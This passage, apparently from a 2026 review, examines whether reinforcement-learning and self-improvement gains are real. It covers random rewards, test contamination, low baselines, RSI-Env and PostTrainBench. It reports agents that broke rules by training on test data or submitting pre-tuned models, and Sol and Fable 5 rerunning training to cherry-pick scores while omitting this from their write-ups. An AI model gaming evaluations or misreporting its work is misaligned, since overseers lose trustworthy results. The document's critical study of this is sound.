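The ranking of the rewards depends partly on when training stops. At step 150, the format reward had added 22.0 points and the random reward 15.6. Random rewards given 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of the time all eventually led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds.

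Even if most of the randomly rewarded answers happen to be right, that shouldn't explain the gains. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so half the answers count as good and half as bad. If most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too, and the effects should cancel out.

Theory predicts the same. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, bring together 58 studies of faulty rewards and describe a measure of how informative a reward is:

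J = 1 − (share of wrong answers it accepts) − (share of right answers it rejects)

A perfect check has J = 1, while a coin flip has J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so a model trained on coin flips should learn nothing. Lv and colleagues found this when they reversed the rewards on some of the practice questions for the general model Qwen2.5-7B. With 40% reversed, the model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards, but with 50% reversed it didn't learn. The 21-point gain from coin flips is therefore an exception that needs explaining.

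Shao and colleagues also tried their rewards on other models. The general Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers, and Llama models gained little from meaningless rewards or got worse. They also reran two published methods, training on majority votes and training on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen but, with few exceptions, did nothing for the other model families.

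### The habit that training amplified

Shao and colleagues argue that the training amplified useful habits the model already had. Their main example is "code reasoning", in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a Python program and predicts its output without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others.

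With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to 95.6%. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the actual gain. Shao and colleagues' own breakdown is similar, with 58.3% of the improvement, on average across the rewards, coming from problems where the model switched from plain language to code.

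The researchers then induced the habit directly by making every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which is bad at this kind of reasoning, from 36.8% to 15.2%. When answers with Python were excluded from the reward, rewarding format no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding incorrect answers still improved its MATH-500 score, so other habits must also matter. One possibility is that the model repeats itself less.

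The useful habit differs even between related models. The general Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but its accuracy was 61.5% without code and 39.9% with it. Nearly all of its improvement came from problems where it stopped using code. Correct rewards also seem to do more than amplify a habit. With them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used more code at first, then less as its plain-language reasoning improved. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of real learning.

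### How a coin flip could favour old habits

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO that discourages an update from multiplying any token's probability by more than 1.2 or less than 0.8. Once the probability has moved past either bound, rewards that would push it further stop counting, but rewards that would push it back still count.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how clipping favours likely tokens. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68 and the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can push the token up but never down. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping can push it either way. Over many random updates, the model becomes more likely to write what it was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping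 off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite with the same model and similar settings. Their runs often improved without clipping, and some runs with clipping got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times larger than the part due to clipping.

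Chen and colleagues suggest instead that strong models have less to lose from random rewards. If n of G attempts are correct, the average loss of useful signal, compared with correct rewards, is

n(G − n)/G

With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct but only 1.75 when 14 are. However, the loss equals the signal that correct rewards would have provided, so random rewards still provide none on average. The formula may explain why random rewards do a strong model little harm, but it doesn't explain why they help. Neither account of the mechanism is settled.

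### Test problems that Qwen could complete from a fragment

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the MATH-500 test problems. They gave models only the beginning of each problem and let them continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact missing words, "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different problem.

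Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included problems from the older test. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3.

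Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding bad answers quickly ruined performance. They conclude that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

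Besides being free of contamination, the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in using long calculations and giving partial credit for close answers. The 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a yearly mathematics contest, allow a closer comparison. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 contest. On the 2025 contest, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, every type of reward except reward for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. Each contest has only 30 problems, but the pattern fits memorisation.

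Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), meaningless rewards also helped Llama, but only on two types of reasoning task. Chen and colleagues used random rewards on a version of Llama that had been trained on a stronger model's solutions. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6%, although both models may also have been trained on the test problems.

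The clearest counterexample is in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), where researchers trained an early version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained no mathematics problems. Each prompt was an instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning, followed by random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was sharply different without the instruction, so the training may have strengthened a general habit of working through a problem and marking the answer clearly. Training can also amplify a habit of recalling memorised solutions, so the two explanations are compatible.

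### Starting scores that were too low

A gain also looks larger if researchers underestimate the model's original ability. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, a set of markers that frames text as a conversation. These models had never learned to use it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought it back to the score it could already get without the template.

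In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, Shao and colleagues report that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training. That is only two points less than the gain from random rewards.

Starting scores for the same model can differ widely between studies. Qwen2.5-7B began at 4.8% on MATH-500 in Lv and colleagues' experiments and at 41.6% in Shao and colleagues'. A method that only made up for the difference in prompts or scoring could appear to add more than 35 points.

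Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the reported score before training was well below the model's official score or its score in a standardised test. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model does when tested properly. Those papers may still describe real elicitation, but a user could get the same benefit from a better prompt.

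### Variation between runs

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much an unchanged model's scores vary. They tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points, with the largest swings on tests of 30 or 40 problems. Running the same model on different hardware moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests.

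In retests of published models under the same conditions, reinforcement learning added little or nothing to models that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. It did improve Qwen2.5-Math base models, but these often still scored lower than Alibaba's own instruction-trained versions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the models the Absolute Zero Reasoner was compared with, was an exception and performed well.

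Chance alone can't explain the random-reward result. On a test of 500 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the gain was 21.4 points. But chance could easily explain a lead of one or two points between methods, especially when the average includes a 30-problem contest.

### Pass@k and what it can show

None of this rules out that correct rewards teach something new. To find out, researchers compare models over many attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

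pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model's score on a test is its average success rate across all the problems. The table shows a hypothetical test with three problems and how often a model solves each one in a single attempt, before training and after two possible kinds of training.

| | Base model | Training that keeps B | Training that loses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 30% | 90% | 95% |
| Problem B | 5% | 60% | 0% |
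| Problem C | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **pass@1** | 11.7% | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| **pass@100** | 66.5% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The first kind of training, elicitation, more than quadruples pass@1 but leaves pass@100 almost unchanged, because the base model already solved problem B about once in 20 attempts. The second kind also raises pass@1 but halves pass@100, because the model now uses one approach so consistently that it never solves B. Success on problem C would indicate a new ability.

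*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found results like those in the last column in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also checked whether the base models were guessing. On the hardest school-level problems that each model could solve, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results are stronger evidence against guessing, because a guess rarely passes every test. In contrast, learning from a stronger model's solutions did let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

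### Longer training and the position in 2026

One reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning) argues that longer training does expand what a model can solve. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general argument that enough time on unfamiliar tasks lets a model discover and reinforce new solutions. It also cites a proof that such training makes no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

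Another reply is that average pass@k can hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Some of these changes could be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256. But when the researchers trained only on the hardest problems, where none of eight attempts had succeeded, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks. Training on easier problems could lower it. The paper therefore attributes the usual decline to overtraining, in which a model keeps practising what it can already do.

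Newer tests still show base models catching up with trained ones. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a base model given 32 attempts scored 36.7% on AIME 2026. One trained version tied with it, and two others scored 30.0% and 26.7%. Those gaps are only two and three problems out of 30, so they are weak evidence of a loss, but no trained version scored higher than the base model.

Researchers who study the models' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end, which the paper presents as evidence of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers the model gave without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The two studies measured different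 things, and a new internal feature doesn't by itself mean the model can solve a new kind of problem.

The survey on reward modelling describes a consensus that the result depends on the task. Training mostly makes success more frequent on tasks the base model can already do, but it may produce new abilities on tasks near the edge of what the model can do. That fits the results from the hardest problems and gives some support to self-teaching systems whose proposers target problems near that edge. But those systems usually estimate difficulty from a handful of attempts, and a problem that the model solves once in eight tries is well within the base model's reach at pass@100.

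### Which claims about self-teaching need a control

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several model families and including a run with meaningless rewards. That run shows how much a model gains from the training procedure without useful feedback, and testing a second family shows whether the result depends on behavior specific to Qwen.

The Absolute Zero Reasoner's Qwen models improved at mathematics after practising only programming, but every version the researchers compared was rewarded for correct answers, as checked by Python. One of the two models was Qwen2.5-7B, which improves at mathematics when it merely stops writing code. These results therefore don't show how much of the gain depended on rewarding correct answers. The smaller gain on Llama is harder to dismiss, because meaningless rewards usually don't help Llama.

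R-Zero needs the control even more, because it relies on majority votes being good enough to learn from. Rewarding majority-vote answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 27.1 points, and rewarding deliberately wrong answers raised it by 24.1, so a gain on a Qwen model is weak evidence that the labels were good. R-Zero's solver may have been able to keep improving with only about half of its labels right because Qwen models can improve even when the labels are wrong. A run with random labels on the same questions would help show how much of the gain depends on correct labels.

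R-Zero also reports results for a second model family, OctoThinker, where the mathematics gains were small. But a poor starting score can inflate gains in a second family too. OctoThinker-8B's general reasoning average nearly doubled after training on questions from an untrained proposer, and the full method added little more. Such a large gain without a trained proposer suggests that the model may have been learning the expected answer format.

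Comparisons between two versions of the same system are safer. DiagEvo did better with diagnosis than without it, and J-Zero did better with a judge that learned than with a frozen one. The two versions in each comparison share the base model, prompts and type of practice, so most of the gain that a random reward would produce should appear in both and cancel out. For these comparisons, repeated runs matter more than a random-reward control. The same systems' total gains over their base models could still include gains that a random reward would produce.

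SEAL's claim that notes help a model learn a passage also holds up, because training on the passage alone barely changed the score. Its claim that rewards taught the model to write better notes is less certain. A suitable control would be to train the model on randomly chosen notes instead of the best ones, to test whether practice alone improves its notes.

AlphaGo Zero does not need a random-reward control. Its network started with random weights, so it had no habits from pretraining that a meaningless reward could bring out, and its games against opponents had no answer key to memorise.

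## RSI-Env and PostTrainBench: AI agents in charge of the whole improvement process

In most of the systems described so far, researchers designed the procedure and the model filled in part of it. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, for example, wrote its own problems, but Zhao and colleagues chose the types of task and the training method. In 2026, several groups gave an AI agent a model, some computing power and a deadline, and let the agent decide how to improve the model. The agents often raised the target score, but they also damaged the model's other abilities, and some of their reports overstated the results.

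### How RSI-Env works

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) had an agent work on itself. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. The agent began as Qwen3.8-27B running in a deliberately simple harness. Zhang and Li used the same model for their five generations of self-editing. The harness gives the model a task and the history so far, carries out one action, adds the result to the history and repeats. The model has one tool for running commands and another for summarising the history when it grows too long.

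The agent may rewrite the harness, retrain the model or do both. For retraining, it can send examples to a training service or set up its own reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues describe the whole system at step t as

Sₜ = (θₜ, Hₜ, Pₜ; R)

where θ stands for the model's weights, H for the harness, P for the saved files and research notes, and R for outside resources such as computers and network access. An update changes θ, H or both. The updated system then runs the next round, starting from the notes its predecessor left.

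A separate program, the Host Controller, checks each new version, stores a copy and measures its abilities. The agent can't edit this program, so it can't do what H59 did in EURISKO and raise its score by altering the records.

The controller accepts a new version if it loads and produces output, even if it is no better. Suppose the agent adds an instruction to check every answer five times, which makes the model run out of tokens on long problems. The new harness still runs, so it replaces the old one and controls the next round. In AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, a new network had to beat the old one before replacing it.

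Under this rule, the agent gets no benchmark feedback, so the final scores don't affect which version survives. They are therefore free of the selection effect that inflated the gate scores in Zhang and Li's experiment. The drawback is that only the agent's own tests can stop a harmful change.

### From no direction to a named benchmark

Each run could last for ten rounds of three hours, with 32 GPUs for training and another 32 for running models. The settings differed in how much the agent knew about its goal:

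- **Open-General:** The agent has to improve its capabilities and decide for itself which ones.
- **Capability-Directed:** The agent gets a broad goal, which is reasoning, knowledge or "agentic" work (multi-step tasks with tools). It doesn't learn which tests the researchers will use.
- **Benchmark-Guided:** The agent gets the name of a test and can ask the controller for its score on it.

Even in the open setting, the agent gets a good deal of advice on how to do research. The prompt includes instructions to build its own tests, make controlled comparisons, study failures, keep a journal and avoid harming existing abilities, but it doesn't give the agent a research direction.

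### What the agent gained and lost

Qu and colleagues tested the final versions on four benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, and AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 practical computing tasks, and a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The fourth benchmark is a fixed sample of 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA.

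The table shows the runs in which the system improved itself. For runs with a named benchmark, it gives only the score on that benchmark.

| Goal | GPQA | AIME | Terminal-Bench | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| No stated direction | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Agentic work | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
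| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |
| AIME 2026 | – | 60.0% | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | – | – | 18.0% | – |
| SimpleQA | – | – | – | 65.6% |

When given no stated direction, the agent made one accepted change to its harness and did not change the weights. It answered 16 more GPQA questions correctly and 24 fewer SimpleQA questions. It spent the rest of its 29 hours testing itself and analysing failures without submitting another version.

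None of the four runs without benchmark feedback improved on every test. On average across the four tests, the open run gained 0.8 points, the knowledge run gained 0.1, and the reasoning run lost 0.9. Only the agentic run clearly improved, by 5.5 points, and most of that gain came from solving five more AIME problems.

The goal was also a poor guide to what improved. The reasoning run gained nothing on AIME, while the agentic and knowledge runs gained far more on it than the run with access to its AIME score. All three runs with a broad goal improved on a matching test, as Qu and colleagues report, but the agentic run's improvement was two more tasks solved out of 89.

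Naming the benchmark helped most on Terminal-Bench, where the agent went from 11 solved tasks to 16. It hurt on SimpleQA, where the agent's final version scored 16.4 points lower than the system it started from, even though the agent could ask for its score on the test. A rule that rejected worse versions would have prevented the drop.

These figures come from one run per goal, and Qu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They state that the GPQA, AIME and SimpleQA scores are averages over three attempts at each question. But each of these scores in the table matches a whole number of correct answers, such as 145 out of 198, which would rarely happen with averages over three attempts. The scores may therefore come from fewer attempts than stated.

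The simple starting harness is another reason for caution, because any ordinary harness might have provided some of the improvement. Comparing the result with Qwen3.8-27B in a standard coding harness would show how much more the agent added.

### A knowledge run with 48 training examples

Qu and colleagues present the knowledge run as their main evidence of recursive self-improvement. The goal set in the prompt was to use knowledge more accurately, including finding and organising information, keeping qualifiers and units, and matching confidence to the evidence.

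The agent first changed its harness, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%, a gain of 15 correct answers out of 500. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples, each a prompt with a suitable response, and had the training service retrain the model on them. The score then rose by another 15 answers, to 88.0%.

So few examples couldn't contain the answers to many unrelated factual questions. They probably changed how the model answered more than what it knew, which would make the gain mostly elicitation.

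The new habits seem to have hurt performance on other benchmarks. The final system answered 24 fewer GPQA questions correctly than the starting system and solved 5 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 11, although it solved four more AIME problems. The prompt had asked the agent to preserve its other abilities. Qu and colleagues report the intermediate version's score only for SimpleQA, so it is unclear whether the harness change or the training caused the declines.

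The run does show an updated system continuing its predecessor's work and making a further gain, but it doesn't show whether the first update made the second one better. The researchers could have tested this by letting the original system write its own training examples and comparing the results, much as Ling and colleagues did for weight edits.

### Stronger teachers that stopped early

In other runs, a stronger outside agent, which Qu and colleagues call a teacher, improved the Qwen system while staying unchanged. The teacher was OpenAI's coding agent Codex with either GPT-5.6 Sol or the newer GPT-6 Astra.

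The stronger models were not consistently better at the job. With the knowledge goal, the Qwen system reached 88.0% on SimpleQA by itself, 86.6% under Sol and 82.0% under Astra. With the agentic goal, it solved 13 Terminal-Bench tasks by itself, 7 under Sol and 8 under Astra. But Astra got the best AIME score with no stated direction, and with AIME as the named target, Sol reached 70.0% and the Qwen system 60.0%. Both teachers also did better when SimpleQA was the target.

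This is weak evidence about which model is the better researcher, because the teachers used little of their time. In the runs without benchmark feedback, Sol stopped after about 1.2 of its 30 hours and Astra after 4 to 7, while the Qwen system used 25 to 29. The teachers' final systems also kept the original weights, whereas the Qwen system retrained itself in two of its four runs.

Sol's open run shows that the number of accepted versions is a poor measure of progress. Sol produced ten new harnesses in 76 minutes, and the controller accepted them all, but the final system solved 11 AIME problems, five fewer than the starting system.

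### PostTrainBench: ten hours to train a small model

In RSI-Env, the agent doing the research was also the one being improved, so a weak result could come from poor research or from a model with little room to improve. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) separated the two roles by having leading agents train much smaller models. By the definition in the first section, this is teaching rather than self-teaching, but it tests a skill that a self-improving agent would need.

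PostTrainBench tests AI agents on post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into a useful assistant. The agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, but no training data or starter code. It may choose any method, but it must not train on the test questions or substitute another model. The four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations.

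In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions for the HumanEval test. It started with about 203,000 training examples, but the command timed out after almost six hours, with training only 38% complete. With four hours left, it cut the training set to 20,000 examples and finished a first version, which solved 28.7% of the test problems it tried. It used some of the remaining time to train on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. The whole run cost $4.62 in model fees.

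As in this run, the agents relied almost entirely on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, and always as a second stage. The agents put most of their effort into preparing data and adjusting settings. They could check their progress on the target benchmark during their runs, so the final scores don't come from a strictly held-out test.

The best agent in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6, with an average score of 23.2%. The developers' own tuned versions of the same base models averaged 51.1%. The table also shows two scores for the untrained base models, the first with the benchmark's standard prompt and the second with a prompt that has worked examples and no chat template.

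| Benchmark | Base model, standard prompt | Base model, better prompt | After training by Opus 4.6 | Developers' tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
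| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' tuning adds fewer points.

Training by Opus 4.6 tripled the standard score, but a better prompt alone would have raised it to 18.1%. The remaining lead of 5.1 points comes entirely from BFCL, which tests whether a model can write correctly formatted requests to software. On the other six benchmarks, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones with a better prompt, or worse. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, because base models often produce the right answer in the wrong format. Like the low starting scores in the Qwen experiments, these formatting errors make the gain look larger than the actual improvement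 in ability.

Agents did beat the developers in a few narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent also trained Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for the official version. Google and Hugging Face had to make models that could hold a conversation, write code and behave safely, while each agent had ten hours to raise a model's score on one test. PostTrainBench doesn't measure how much the models got worse at everything else.

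The harness affected scores as much as it does elsewhere. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness but 7.7% in an open-source one, barely above the untrained models' score.

### Scores that came from shortcuts

Some agents raised their scores by breaking the rules. A few trained on test material, and one submitted a model that its developer had already tuned. Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the code and data from each run, and gave any run that broke the rules the base model's score, so the published averages exclude gains from the violations that the audit caught.

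The audit raised 23 flags against five of the agents tested later in the study. Opus 4.6 had the highest average score and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second in average score and had no flags, so breaking the rules was not necessary for a high score.

The agents usually knew the rules. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted a restriction early on but ignored it after hours of failed training. Rank and colleagues suspect that the restriction was no longer in the text the model could see. If so, a harness that repeated the rules might prevent some violations, but not those in which an agent tried to disguise what it had done.

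The audit can miss violations or flag runs that followed the rules. This matters for the 89% result on BFCL, because the audit repeatedly found the same agent breaking the rules on that benchmark.

### Results since March

Agents had been improving quickly before the benchmark appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 9.9%, Opus 4.5, from November, averaged 17.1%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% a few months later.

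*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives newer scores for three of the four base models. On Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing 79% of the gap to Alibaba's own tuned version, which scored 44.8%. In March, Opus 4.6 had closed 36% of the gap across all four models. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because the March figure includes the other three models, which may be harder to train.

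Sol's version of Qwen3-4B beat Alibaba's on BFCL, by 93.5% to 84.0%, and came within three points of it on the science and health tests. Unlike the March results, this gain is too large and broad to attribute to function calling. The biggest remaining gap was in creative writing, where Sol's version scored 13.6% and Alibaba's 49.2%. An agent can't check a story as easily as a sum, which may be why Sol made so little progress there. Claude Opus 4.8 did better at writing, with 37.2%, but averaged only 30.8% overall.

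Other groups have raised scores by giving agents a more structured way of working. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several of these methods. DataMaster keeps a tree of attempts at preparing data and a record of what worked. AutoTrainess divides the job into planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and record-keeping. ANDES uses reports on a model's weaknesses to decide what data to generate next, much as DiagEvo does. In all three, people designed the research procedure, so a higher score doesn't mean that the agent needed less help. RSI-Dojo instead gives a model many post-training tasks to practise on, so that it can learn the skill itself.

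### Can an agent invent a training method?

The agents in PostTrainBench mostly applied methods that people had already published. A system that keeps improving itself would eventually need new ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that directly tested whether AI can develop new methods.

Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had no internet access and had never seen the paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI then compared their improvement with SDPO's.

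Sol's method delivered 15% of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's brought no improvement. The 15% compares scores after similar amounts of training time, which matters because Sol's method made training much slower. A more generous reading gives Sol 35%. The gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to, not from a new idea.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still didn't fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate test, the researchers gave Fable 5 the paper, but the model still fell short of the original result. Implementing a complicated idea was therefore part of the difficulty, along with coming up with it.

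The experiment used only one human method, and a paper that researchers thought worth publishing is a high standard for one attempt. Two case studies had similar results, though. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on two research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both of the resulting papers.

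### Reports that overstated the results

The write-ups by Sol and Fable 5 were misleading. When their methods didn't work, both models repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Keeping the luckiest of many runs can make a useless method appear to work. The transcripts show that both models recognised this and went ahead anyway, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

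Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the agents' mechanisms at length, though these did little, and barely mentioned the existing work the agents had drawn on. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, the researchers had to check every result themselves, which reduces the value of handing the work to an agent.

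A self-improving system has the same problem, but no person is there to check its work. In RSI-Env's open setting, the agent decides what to change based on its own tests, and its successor starts from the notes it leaves. If the agent records a lucky result in its journal as a real improvement, later rounds will build on it. The prompt forbids the agent from claiming improvements it hasn't measured, but the agent could still measure the same thing repeatedly and record only the best score. In Epoch AI's experiment, people could compare the write-ups with transcripts and training logs. In RSI-Env, the controller's independent scores provide a similar check, but only for the four abilities they cover.

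### What the laboratories report

AI companies describe much heavier use of AI in their own research. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its model research and development under human supervision, as mentioned in the first section. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It added that such figures alone don't measure research progress.

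METR, an independent research organisation, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which mainly assisted human researchers who remained in control.

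Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures measure different things, since faster individual work may not remove the slowest step in a project. But the gap between them is a reason not to measure progress by people's impressions of their own productivity. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much. Anthropic also withheld details of what was driving the acceleration, so outsiders can't check how much of it came from AI-led work.

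## How to test whether a gain is real and what caused it

Nobody can run Anthropic without AI to see how much slower its research would be. A self-teaching loop is much easier to study, because researchers can run it with and without an ingredient. The effect of the ingredient is

effect = S(with it) − S(without it)

where S is the score on the same held-out test. Everything else has to match, including the base model, the prompt, the computing power and the number of attempts at each question.

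The harness has to match too. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents collected training data to improve small language models. With the same model behind the agent, the average gain ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points depending on the harness.

### A full set of comparisons for one loop

Suppose a model teaches itself to use the booking library from the first section. It finds features it gets wrong, writes practice tasks about them and trains on the solutions that work when run with the library. Its score rises from 20% to 68%. The table gives invented results for this loop and its control arms.

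| Version | Score | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, original prompt | 20% | – |
| Base model, best prompt | 31% | The starting score was too low |
| Base model, best prompt and extra attempts | 45% | More computing power would have done as well |
| Loop with random rewards | 38% | Training brought out old habits, whatever it rewarded |
| Same training on tasks that people chose | 66% | Any sensible practice would have worked |
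| Loop without the gap-finding step | 61% | Finding gaps made no difference |
| Full loop | 68% | – |

The best prompt cuts the apparent gain from 48 points to 37. Every arm below it in the table, including the full loop, should use the same prompt.

The third version gets the computing power that the loop used for practice. If practice used as much as 10,000 attempts and the test has 500 tasks, the base model gets 20 extra attempts at each task. It can run its solutions in the library and choose one, but it can't see the hidden tests. The loop still leads by 23 points. The number of extra attempts also depends on how much the system will be used, because the loop practices only once. Spread over 5,000 tasks, the same computing power allows only two extra attempts at each.

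The Qwen experiments showed why a random-reward run is needed. This run should reward solutions at random, at the same rate as the library accepts them. The two runs then differ only in whether the reward depends on the answer, so the 30-point lead over the random-reward run measures the value of accurate feedback.

The human-chosen tasks should match the loop's in number and go through the same training and checks. In this example, the human-chosen tasks work almost as well as the loop's, so the loop may save people the effort of writing tasks, but there is little sign that it writes better ones.

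In the last control, the proposer writes as many tasks as before, but about features picked at random. If the number of tasks changed too, the comparison would mix the effect of finding gaps with the effect of practising more.

### Why the effects of separate steps need not add up

In this example, gap-finding adds 7 points, but only in a loop that has all the other steps. OpenSkill's results on social-reasoning problems show how much those steps can matter.

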